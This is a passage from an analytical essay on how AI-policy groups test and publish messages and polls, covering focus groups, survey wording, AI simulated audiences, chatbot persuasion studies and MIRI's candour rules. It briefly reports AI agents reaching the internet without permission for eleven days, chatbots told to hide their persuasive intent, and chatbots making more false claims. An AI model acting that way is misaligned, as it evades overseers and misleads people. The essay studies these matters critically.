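AI executives do make promises like these, so the script had some basis in reality. But Engagious doesn't say who wrote it. If the same people wrote both scripts, they had little reason to make this one good. The firm says it rewrote the safety script after the first round but doesn't mention revising this one.

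The participants raised better objections. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, although most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A strong opposition script would have started with these objections. An AI group could set its messages against the strongest opposing one, as the Potential Energy Coalition did with its climate messages, or go further and ask opponents of regulation to write the other side's script.

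A larger British study suggests that a more modest optimistic message would have been harder to beat, at least at first. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a philanthropically funded survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025. Its online edition, Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, gives dial-test results for five messages on a scale from 0 to 100. The optimistic message promised that Britain could lead the world in trusted AI, with clear rules based on risk. Ten seconds in, it averaged 62.5, the highest of the five, while a message about preventing "runaway risks" from AI averaged 53.9, the lowest. The "runaway risks" message also finished lowest, at 66.1.

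People then gave each message a considered rating, and this time the optimistic message came last, with 67.1. Among the group Stone calls Alarmed Populists, it scored 61, while the warning about runaway risks scored 77. A campaign relying on these ratings would have dropped the optimistic message instead of the warning, which it would have dropped based on the dial test. Engagious's optimistic script might have lost even if someone had written it well, but a dial test is a poor way to judge that.

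The British results also show that dial readings can be hard to interpret. When the message about workers described corporations replacing British staff with AI, two groups' ratings fell below 50, the neutral point. Stone takes this as a sign that the message was working, because people were rejecting the prospect and not the message. But when the warning about runaway risks scored low, he concludes that people weren't engaging with it. He may be right both times, but the dial readings alone can't show it. A listener horrified by the Hugging Face story could turn the dial down because she hates what she is hearing, or up because she finds it convincing.

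Stone advises campaigners to approach long-term risks through things people can already see, such as a data centre planned for their town, and to convey urgency "without catastrophising". He also tells them never to present AI itself as acting, because people build these systems and decide how to use them. Engagious's story breaks this last rule by describing a model that escapes.

In Stone's focus groups, one woman called the warning about losing control "scaremongering". Another said you could just "pull the plug out and it's gone". The Hugging Face incident, which happened after these focus groups, bears directly on the second objection. OpenAI did pull the plug, and as far as its account shows, that stopped the agents. But by then the agents had been getting onto the internet without permission for eleven days, because the people who could have stopped them didn't know what the agents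 were doing.

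## Poll results published as evidence of what the public thinks about AI

A group that tests its wording on voters can also publish the percentages and tell politicians and journalists that they show what the public wants. The crafted talk that Jacobs and Shapiro describe is aimed at voters, whereas these results are aimed at people in power, who often see the answers without the carefully worded questions that produced them.

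*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a 2026 slide deck from Blue Rose Research, combines both uses. Blue Rose, a polling firm that works for Democrats, argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat" from an economy already rigged for the elite. It cites online surveys of 6,265 people in December 2025, 8,559 in January 2026, and 2,716 and 6,594 in March. In these surveys, 64% said America is rigged for the elite, and 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

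The slides end with a message test. Blue Rose pooled experiments on more than a thousand videos in the style of social media posts and measured how much each video increased support for Democrats. Videos that discussed AI in populist terms did better than those on other topics. The example script begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It then promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, along with guaranteed housing and health care, and says that corporations and billionaires will pay.

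### ITIF's charges

*Polling as Propaganda*, a reply from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the survey "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". ITIF has its own interests here, since *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its donors, and Blue Rose reports support for taxing the companies that profit most from AI. ITIF doesn't mention its donors in the reply, nor does Blue Rose describe its clients in the slides. ITIF's charges still have to be checked one at a time, because some are much stronger than others.

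ITIF says the last slide shows that the survey's real purpose is to find rhetoric that helps Democrats. That was clearly the purpose of the video experiments. The opinion surveys can still be informative, since a party that wants to win needs accurate polls. But the party doesn't need to publish all of them, so readers can reasonably wonder what Blue Rose didn't publish.

ITIF also complains of false choices. One question asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", or give those companies incentives to innovate, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. The question is lopsided, though less so than ITIF makes it look, because ITIF's quotation of the second option cuts the words about America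 outcompeting the rest of the world in AI. The only downside given for helping workers is limited profits for tech companies, while the downside of helping the companies is that people lose their jobs. Anyone who wanted to do both had to pick one or say they weren't sure.

Everyone read the same wording, and 50% of Trump voters chose the workers, compared with 67% of Harris voters. That difference is informative, so ITIF goes too far in concluding that the answers are no evidence of what people want.

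ITIF overlooked a worse question. According to one slide, voters want those who benefit from AI to pay for protecting workers, but the question offered only two ways to pay, a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and a tax on people with more than $50 million.

The charge of priming seems to be mistaken. ITIF says Blue Rose told people that the economy was rigged and then treated their agreement as confirmation. But the phrases ITIF quotes come from a summary Blue Rose wrote after the surveys, and the 64% comes from a December question that doesn't mention AI. Earlier questions in that survey could still have influenced the answers, but outsiders can't check this because the slides don't show the question order.

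ITIF is right that Blue Rose treats two separate worries as one. The slides include no question on whether people connect AI with the cost of living, and AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other. Blue Rose also writes that 57% of Americans say "the world is moving too fast for them to keep up", but the only matching result in the slides is for a question about the pace of AI.

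ITIF questions whether there is a cost-of-living crisis, pointing out that median wages have grown modestly. Blue Rose's evidence for one is that 61% of people said life had become less affordable over the past year. But 83% of Harris voters said so, compared with only 40% of Trump voters, which suggests that many people were partly giving their opinion of the president.

Blue Rose found that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, and that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of burying the first result and leading with the second, but both are on the same slide and neither is in the summary. ITIF also leaves out another question on that slide, which asked about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole. On that question, only 18% were optimistic and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF says the 44% "reflects actual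 public sentiment", but the share of optimists was less than half as large when the question had different wording and perhaps different answer options.

The claim about 75% of jobs is the hardest thing in the slides to defend. Blue Rose gives no source for it, and ITIF says mainstream research comes nowhere near it. Somebody may have made such a projection, but "is projected to" makes it sound like a standard forecast. ITIF overstates its case when it says Blue Rose measured how well this claim moves voters. Blue Rose measured the effect of whole videos, and this one also offered free health care. Testing the video without the claim would show how much of its effect depends on the claim.

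### The claim that over 80% want safety testing

Groups that warn about AI publish polls too. The AI Policy Institute exists to persuade policymakers and the public that superintelligent AI poses catastrophic risks and needs public oversight, and it has a sister organisation that campaigns for laws. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reported early in 2026 that 81% of voters in toss-up House districts, and 81% in states with competitive Senate races, preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation.

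The question offered two options. Under no regulation, AI companies would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under guardrails, companies would have to take safety measures, including measures against AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. The question didn't mention testing or any drawback of guardrails.

In a separate question, the institute described a bill that would require companies to test the most powerful systems before releasing them, and gave one argument for it and one against. The table shows support among Democrats and Republicans in three polls: AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) for the House districts, AI Policy Institute (2026) for the Senate states, and AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) for the whole country.

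| | House districts, January | Senate states, February | National, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails rather than no regulation | D 85%, R 78% | D 82%, R 81% | D 82%, R 77% |
| Bill requiring safety tests | D 77%, R 76% | D 74%, R 73% | D 72%, R 72% |

Support for testing is broad and almost equal in the two parties, but it never reaches 80%.

In June, the AI Policy Institute did get above 80% agreement in both parties with three agree-or-disagree statements. One said that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% agreed overall. The statement makes two claims and gives no opposing view, and people answering surveys tend to agree with the statements they are shown. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the poll, the institute says it used "no advocacy-push items", which is hard to accept for this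 statement.

Safe to Say's *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you*, a guide for people who lobby on AI, suggests the talking point that "84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats already agree" that AI needs testing standards. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* credits the 84% to the institute's Senate poll, but the figure came from a different survey. The Senate poll found that 73% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats favoured the testing bill.

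The numbers match those in a University of Maryland survey from the summer of 2025. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the government to test AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in health care, banking and employment. The tests would look for bias, security weaknesses and violations of regulations. A person can want a bank's loan software tested for bias without having an opinion on whether a new chatbot needs to be tested for bioweapons risks.

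The Maryland survey itself was unusually careful. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, all reviewed by experts on both sides. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating these programs convincing, but 79% still favoured the tests.

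Other polling suggests that the majority for AI rules is real. Gallup found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. It is less clear who people want to write the rules. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, 62% preferred government-led standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Gallup let respondents favour more than one approach, and 54% wanted the government to make rules while 53% wanted companies to write a shared set.

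### Message tests and push polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body for American pollsters, condemns push polls, which AAPOR (2022) describes as political telemarketing disguised as research. The caller asks only one or a few questions, usually all negative and all about the same candidate or issue, and may give a false organisation name. The campaign may call many thousands of people, because it wants to persuade them and doesn't need their answers.

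A legitimate message test can contain attacks as harsh as a push poll's. But it usually asks more questions, including some about age and party, mentions both sides or more than one candidate, and interviews between 400 and 1,500 people. AAPOR treats these features as signs of a survey's purpose and says there will be exceptions.

Blue Rose wasn't running push polls by this standard, because it wanted the answers. Its samples were well above 1,500, but AAPOR was mostly describing telephone surveys, and sample size may be a poorer guide to push polling now that testing is cheap. If Blue Rose showed each of its thousand videos to 500 people, which is only a guess, its research involved half a million viewings of campaign material.

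A survey can avoid being a push poll and still mistreat the people who take it. *Push polls*, by the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, says that serious polls can include "explosive or even incorrect information" without becoming advocacy. AAPOR also accepts message testing as legitimate, but it asks whether each test contains false or misleading statements and whether it treats respondents with fairness and respect. A campaign might have a good reason to show people a false claim, such as measuring the damage done by an opponent's lie, and it could correct the claim afterwards. Blue Rose was looking for messages that would help its own side, and the slides don't mention any correction.

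### Respondents, voters and officials

Respondents are the easiest group to protect. If the 75% claim has no basis, the pollster could tell them so in a sentence at the end of the survey. AAPOR's distinction is mainly about respondents, but a pollster can treat all of them honestly and still mislead the people who read the results.

Voters mostly get those results from the press. Gizmodo reported the Blue Rose findings under the headline *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, where "recognize" presents an opinion as a fact. Gizmodo did quote the words about outcompeting the world that ITIF cut. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support a formal government review of advanced AI models. That question compared the review with the way new drugs are checked. Another question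 about a formal review in the same poll left out the comparison and gave arguments on both sides, and support was 64% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. The party divide that the newspaper's readers learned about therefore depends on how the question is worded.

Some outlets don't even check that a poll took place. AAPOR (2026) reported in August that at least one news outlet, several polling aggregators and a candidate had shared poll results that an organisation later admitted inventing.

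Misleading officials probably matters most, because they can act on a poll result immediately. Safe to Say recommends giving congressional staff results for each party as "political cover", so that a member of Congress knows she can support a policy without losing her next primary. That information is useful if it is correct. But if a Republican backs tests for the most powerful AI models because 84% of her party's voters supposedly want them, she is relying on answers about a different kind of AI.

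Groups also aim polls at particular politicians. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) surveyed the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had proposed a bill to stop states regulating the development of AI models, and announced "widespread opposition to their AI agenda". In its press release, the group says the bill would open "a mile-wide legal loophole for Big Tech". Before changing their minds, the two representatives would want to know whether the poll gave voters a description like that or a neutral one.

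The choice of alternatives can matter as much as the description. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 57% of voters said they would ban new data centres in their community if the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation. Support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with guardrails. An opponent of a data centre and its developer could therefore each give a county official a true figure that favours their side.

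Even a fair question about a policy doesn't show how much voters care about it. The 72% of Republicans who support a testing bill may never choose a candidate because of it. A politician who also knew that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues would have a better idea of the risk she is taking.

### What publication would cure

The AI Policy Institute deserves credit for publishing every question in its June poll with the results. It reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, and said that the size of the majority "depends on the question". A group that published only the 78% would be choosing its evidence the same way as a group that publishes whichever message shifted opinion most in tests.

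Publishing full results lets outsiders catch mistakes, including the institute's own. The institute reported that the widest partisan gap in the study was 11 points, on export controls, but its published results include a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans preferring a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. Its chart of Republican support is headed "every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but leaves out government-led standards, which 61% of Republicans chose, and shared safety standards with other countries, which 49% supported.

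Blue Rose prints the wording of most of the questions it reports, but readers would need the full questionnaires, with the questions in order, to judge what it left out or whether earlier questions influenced later answers. The firm also helped to run a more open survey of 5,660 adults. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) presents that survey, and anyone can download the data.

Publishing the losing messages would be even more useful. If Blue Rose released the scripts of its thousand videos with the lift of each, fact-checkers could measure the correlation between lift and accuracy in real political messages, some of them about AI. The firm would be giving its opponents research that Democrats may have paid for, so it might agree only after an election.

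Publication can't help respondents who have already seen a false claim, and it helps everyone else only if somebody reads the published material. The Maryland researchers described their question publicly in August 2025, but Safe to Say still used the answer to support a different policy. A campaign can reduce this risk by naming the subject of the question in the same sentence as the number: "84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats want the government to test AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job."

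## AI models as writers and test audiences for messages

Safe to Say, the guide that used the Maryland survey to support a different policy, tests its messages on AI models playing the audience, not on people. According to its *Who builds this — and why*, a communications strategist with four years of federal policy experience runs the project, which aims to give groups that want AI laws the kind of message testing that the Potential Energy Coalition offers climate campaigners. Safe to Say publishes free advice on what to tell congressional staff, journalists and the public when an AI story breaks.

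### How the screening works

The process has four stages: research, drafting, testing and synthesis. In the testing stage, 17 AI "audience models" play policymakers' staff, journalists or members of the public and react to the drafts. Each model first decides whether its character would read the message at all. This step is useful because people on a paid survey panel read things they would normally ignore. The strategist can overrule the models, for example when a message scores well but relies on something that research shows will backfire later. None of the four stages checks the facts in the finished message.

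A retelling test then simulates people passing the message on. In Safe to Say's example, the message says that AI companies have spent $175 million "buying elections", that their advertisements never mentioned AI, and that such spending should be banned. A staffer describes it to a colleague, who tells a partner, who tells a friend. By the end, the message is only that some people want to ban tech companies from donating to campaigns. Safe to Say counts the original message as lost because the $175 million and the detail about the advertisements have disappeared.

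Legislators hear most arguments second-hand, so it helps to know what reaches them. But the verdict in this example is odd, because the original message's request, a ban on political spending, did reach the friend. The content of the advertisements was not in the original, so it could not have been lost in the retelling.

### "Standards" instead of "regulation"

Safe to Say advises campaigners to say "standards" and avoid "ban" and "regulation". It argues that "regulation" makes conservatives think about freedom and control, while "safety standards" makes them think about fairness, because other industries have to meet them too. Safe to Say's *The other side tests its messaging. You should too* claims that switching from "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people.

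The Potential Energy Coalition's finding about "mandate", "ban" and "phaseout" came from a survey on climate policy. According to The Hill's *Broad global majorities support urgent climate action*, the gap in support was often 9 points and reached 20 only "in extreme cases". The Hill doesn't list "regulation" among the words. People didn't object to every restriction, since 76% agreed that the world shares a responsibility to limit carbon pollution. The same pattern may hold for AI, but *Safe to Say* cites no experiment that compared "standards" with "regulation" in a message about AI.

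If a group wants companies to run certain tests and reach a certain score before releasing a model, "safety standards" is a clearer term than "regulation", which could mean a licence, a tax or a rule about what chatbots may say. Safe to Say's comparison with airlines, drug companies and electricians also helps, because none of them can opt out of their safety rules.

Standards can be voluntary, and an industry can write its own. A senator could agree that AI needs standards and then vote to let AI companies set them, which is probably not what the group wanted. The word leaves out even more if the group wants to limit computing power or let officials block a product. People who distrust government control have a relevant objection to such a law, and Safe to Say recommends "standards" partly because the word keeps that objection from coming to mind.

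A group could avoid both words and say, "AI companies should have to pass government safety tests before releasing their most powerful models, and the government should be able to stop a release that fails." It could check whether readers take "standards" to mean the same thing by asking them who would write the rules and what would happen to a company that ignored them. The group risks little by being specific, since the AI Policy Institute found that more than 70% of each party supported a bill requiring such tests.

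### A rewrite that changed the request

Safe to Say shows how it rewrote the message about election spending in five stages, and says that only the frame changed, not the core facts. But the first version calls for a ban on AI companies' political spending, while the last says that AI needs testing standards. Somebody could easily want one of these laws without the other, so the rewriting replaced the original request rather than making it sound milder.

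The final version also says that the AI industry spent $175 million on super PACs (political fundraising groups) "instead of meeting standards". An intermediate draft divides this into $125 million for a group backed by OpenAI and $50 million for one funded by Anthropic. But Public First Action, the group Anthropic funded, campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The message therefore counts $50 million for a group that supports AI rules as money spent to avoid them.

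The word "spent" is doubtful too. A CNBC analysis republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026) found that the two biggest AI groups had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million of it on congressional candidates by the end of June. The $175 million probably includes money the groups had raised but not yet spent. The final message also says that they "ran ads about everything except AI", but *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says only that most of the advertising doesn't mention AI.

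Safe to Say kept the line about the ads partly because it survived three simulated retellings, but an exaggeration can survive retelling as well as a fact can, and perhaps better.

### What simulated audiences can predict

Safe to Say acknowledges that its screening is "not polling", and not a focus group or a prediction engine either. It tells users to "start here, not finish here". But elsewhere the site says that the stress-tested message "changes minds" and offers talking points to use before the next meeting in Congress. A campaigner who takes up that offer will be trying the message on real people for the first time in the meeting.

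Simulated audiences can be accurate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, an AI model played 20 different customers who chose between pairs of sales pitches, and the researchers trained another model on the pitches that most of them preferred. The simulated customers chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's 55.9% of the time. Real people did so in 56.2% of 925 similar comparisons. The paper also cites research in which GPT-4's predictions of 476 effects from 70 social science experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real results.

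Predicting which of 20 similar sentences will do best is probably harder than predicting the results of the 70 experiments. Those experiments covered many subjects, so some effects would have been much larger than others, while the differences between messages in a typical test are small. Safe to Say hasn't published any comparison between its simulated staffers and real ones.

Simulated audiences can also miss false claims. In the sales experiment, the simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they had no way to know when a model made something up. One trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description didn't mention silicone. In a similar test with election messages, training raised the share containing disinformation from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for another. Those increases are small, and one of the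 models became more accurate in social media posts after training.

### Whether more persuasive chatbots are less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues have the best direct evidence on whether optimising for persuasion reduces accuracy. In their 2025 study of chatbots arguing about British politics, they ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

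The researchers then had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most of the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | −16 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
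| Using that version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open-source models) | No clear change | +4.9 points |

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

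The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. With the most persuasive combination of methods, they made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of those were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive chatbots made about three times as many accurate claims as average and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive. Most likely, the chatbots made more mistakes as they tried to include more facts.

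That is fairly good news for people who write short messages. A slogan makes only one or two claims, which someone can check before publishing it, whereas nobody can check thousands of live conversations in time. Picking the best of a dozen replies, the method most like a message test, also reduced accuracy by only about two points. The larger losses came from how the chatbots were told to argue or how their developers had trained them.

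Campaigners who use chatbots to write drafts have more reason to worry. If they ask for persuasive drafts full of evidence, they are giving the instruction that reduced accuracy the most in these experiments. Checking each claim separately would also miss a message that misleads by combining true claims, such as one that adds together the spending of groups on opposite sides.

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), newer models were also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

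### Changing minds and getting signatures

Most of this research measures what people say they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. The researchers recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address on a separate petition page. People in the control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling.

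The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, and also increased donations to the organisations behind the petitions. But the versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

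Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves because they rest on few data points. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be as high as 0.55 in the first study and nearly 0.8 in the second. The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence. In the first study, telling the AI to give people information about the issue raised support almost three times as much as other instructions, but it didn't produce more signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best of the eight strategies at raising support and the worst at getting signatures.

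One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters already agree with the petition, but they may need encouragement to sign it.

Anyone who picks messages by survey response should therefore be clear about what the campaign needs. A message that raises support for an AI law may suit a campaign to change opponents' minds but not a petition. Asking people what would make them act doesn't solve the problem. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, the researcher Ganga Shreedhar says people claimed to prefer gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent ones did better in a test on 350,000 people.

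The choice of outcome measure also affects how manipulative the winning message is likely to be. The information strategy gave people reasons to care about the issue. The commitment escalation strategy led them from agreeing with a general value to promising to sign, so that refusing would seem inconsistent. It raised signatures by 20.6 points over the control group, compared with 16.2 for information. A group that selected messages by signatures alone would therefore choose commitment escalation over information.

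Other strategies are easier to defend. One was to ask people to plan when and how they would sign, which resembles reminding a patient about a flu shot she already wants. But all the models had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade people, which is manipulative if manipulation means hidden influence. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards, which a campaign probably wouldn't do.

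*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a tech founder, recommends continuously testing language about AI against real actions such as petition clicks and emails to representatives. Those actions would be a better measure of what campaigns need than a survey of how concerned people are. But a campaign that relies on such tests could gradually stop explaining itself, unless it also checks what the people who clicked understood.

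The gains from such testing may be modest. The best strategy got only 7.5 points more signatures than the worst, and even the worst got 16 points more than no persuasive conversation. Finding people who will talk to a chatbot for seven minutes without being paid may matter much more than choosing its strategy.

### Screening thousands of drafts without asking anyone

Testing messages on people is expensive. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants. At that price, showing each of a thousand drafts to 100 people would cost more than $800,000. AI models can write and score a thousand drafts for very little money, and Safe to Say describes its method as narrowing down "thousands of message candidates". Testing on models could help groups that can't afford a survey panel, and it avoids showing false claims to respondents who may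 go on believing them.

A larger number of drafts doesn't make up for a poor simulation, however. The earlier model of lift and accuracy works here too. If $s$ is the correlation between a draft's simulated score and its real lift, and $m_n$ is how many standard deviations the best of $n$ drafts typically stands above the average, the draft with the best simulated score has an expected real lift of

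$$s \times m_n$$

standard deviations above the average draft. For 1,000 drafts, $m_n$ is 3.24. If $s$ is 0.3, the winner is expected to be 0.97 standard deviations better than average, which is slightly worse than testing four drafts perfectly on real people. To match a perfect test of 20 drafts, where the winner averages 1.87, $s$ would have to be about 0.58. Nobody knows what it is for messages about AI.

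When a message wins a survey test by luck, testing it on new respondents will usually expose this. But if the same AI model plays all 17 characters in a simulation, they may all reflect the same mistake about what voters like, and running the simulation again won't reveal it because the mistake will recur every time. It is more sensible to use the models to cut a thousand drafts to ten and then test those ten on people.

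Generating so many drafts also makes a campaign more likely to test and choose a false message. Mara, the imaginary advocate who picked her message by lift, published a true sentence only because nobody on her staff had thought of the false one that would have beaten it. A model that writes thousands of drafts will probably produce it. Staff who write 20 drafts themselves will also notice if one is a lie, but nobody will read thousands. The group therefore needs to set its accuracy floor before the models start, for example by giving them a list of verified facts and rejecting any draft that goes beyond it, and someone should still read the finalists.

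A persuasion score won't show whether a draft uses manipulative techniques, so the group has to check for them separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

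Simulated audiences also weaken the defence that message testing is a way of listening. A campaign that has tested its messages only on AI models hasn't heard from any voters, even if its final message sounds like them. Simulated audiences may also miss confusion that real readers would have. In the invented test of statements about researchers' estimates, many readers didn't understand one statement because they didn't know what a median was. An AI model can explain what a median is, and it may not reliably simulate a reader who can't.

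People make mistakes that campaigners wouldn't think to look for, such as blaming climate change on plastics. An AI model playing an American voter might make similar mistakes, but a campaign would have to ask some Americans to find out whether they actually make them too.

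## MIRI's policy of stating its view plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, says it decides what to tell the public by asking what is true rather than what people will accept. It worked mainly on technical research until about 2022, and now warns that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's stated objective in its 2024 communications strategy is to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

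### The rules and the reasons for them

Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay close to accepted opinion and avoid seeming weird. MIRI rejected the advice, arguing that plenty of other groups already water down the message and that only the full version would move governments to take drastic action. It also said that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and "know when they're being manipulated".

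MIRI's writers have since published the rules they work under. They say only what they believe, label guesses as guesses, and don't knowingly use weak arguments. They ask for exactly what they think is necessary, so when they call for an international halt that might last decades, they aren't exaggerating to leave room for negotiation. They try to sound as alarmed as the situation warrants and no more, and they don't hide their goals.

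These rules would prevent several of the practices that looked worst in other campaigns. A group that mainly feared extinction couldn't circulate a petition about chatbots and children without mentioning extinction. The rule on arguments also requires more than accuracy. A writer couldn't use a true sentence about an executive's survival bunker to argue for a law if they thought the bunker was no reason to support it.

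One MIRI writer, a former English teacher, admitted late in 2024 that the team had published disappointingly little because MIRI's standards were so hard to meet. The writer also feared that readers would mistake lively prose for a sales pitch and discount it. The writer described MIRI as "barely in the persuasion business", because it shows people the facts and expects them to find its conclusion as logical as it does.

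### Choosing a tone because it works

MIRI offers no evidence that audiences can always tell when somebody is manipulating them. If they could, honesty would never put a campaign at a disadvantage. In the British petition experiments, AI models instructed to hide their persuasive purpose still got many more people to sign.

MIRI also cares more about persuasion than its writer's remark suggests. It says it considered the alternatives and chose a blunt tone because that tone has "the best chance of real success". It asks supporters who share its material to report how the material performs. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, its president, Nate Soares, says that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so people who treat the danger as obvious and serious will get a better hearing than people who seem ashamed to mention it. He also recommends speaking with authority, for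 example by asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't.

A confident manner affects listeners even when the argument is bad, though it is also some evidence that the speaker is sincere. The appeal to authority is weaker than it sounds. Many eminent people do think AI could cause a catastrophe, which fairly answers anyone who calls the idea fringe. But half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 5% or less, so the researchers' authority doesn't support MIRI's much more confident claim.

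MIRI's rules limit what its staff can say but leave them free to say it as effectively as they can, so they can choose a tone for its effect. Groups that test messages also consider results when choosing what to say, so MIRI differs from them less than it first appears. MIRI does rule out more in advance, and in 2024 it relied mostly on judgement, while other groups used survey panels.

Klenk would ask what MIRI would have done if it had expected candour to fail. The reasons MIRI gives in its strategy are largely about what works, so a suspicious reader could conclude that it is honest only when it expects honesty to work. Its staff talk as if they would be honest even when they didn't expect it to work. In a discussion of *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, the LessWrong post that announced MIRI's 2025 book, one employee promised never to tell people something false in order to lead them to a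 correct belief.

MIRI's plan also gives it a practical reason to want politicians to understand the risk. MIRI thinks they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they grasp that superintelligence would kill their own children. A petition signature is useful even if the signer misread the leaflet, but a senator who votes for a halt without understanding why will probably abandon it as soon as it looks expensive.

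### What MIRI tested in its book

In their 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence.

Soares and Yudkowsky did try out their book on readers. When a commenter on *Eliezer and I wrote a book* asked whether informed sceptics had read the drafts, Soares replied that "our focus groups" had mostly been people who knew nothing about the subject, because the book was for them. He added that he and his colleagues had spent plenty of time arguing with sceptics elsewhere. Another commenter guessed that more than 100 people had read the book and commented on it, and that some of their comments had shaped the result. One of MIRI's writers recalled a year of cutting and revising to make the book easier to follow.

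Soares doesn't say what the focus groups were asked. They were an informal comprehension test if the aim was to find the passages where readers got lost, but closer to a test of lift if participants were asked which argument frightened them most. The emphasis on accessibility suggests the aim was comprehension.

Nobody at MIRI seems to have tested the title or the cover. Several people discussing Soares's announcement thought the cover looked amateurish. One wanted to see A/B tests, in which different people see different versions, before he would believe the cover was hard to improve. Another said a focus group could settle the matter cheaply, as long as it was made up of people who buy books at airports, not LessWrong readers.

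*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is subtitled "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" in the United States and "The Case Against Superintelligent AI" in Britain. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably think both subtitles are accurate, so a rule of saying only what they believe wouldn't settle which to use. Somebody had to choose on other grounds, such as a publisher's sense of what British readers would buy, and could also have chosen by testing the subtitles on readers.

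### Message testing arrives in 2026

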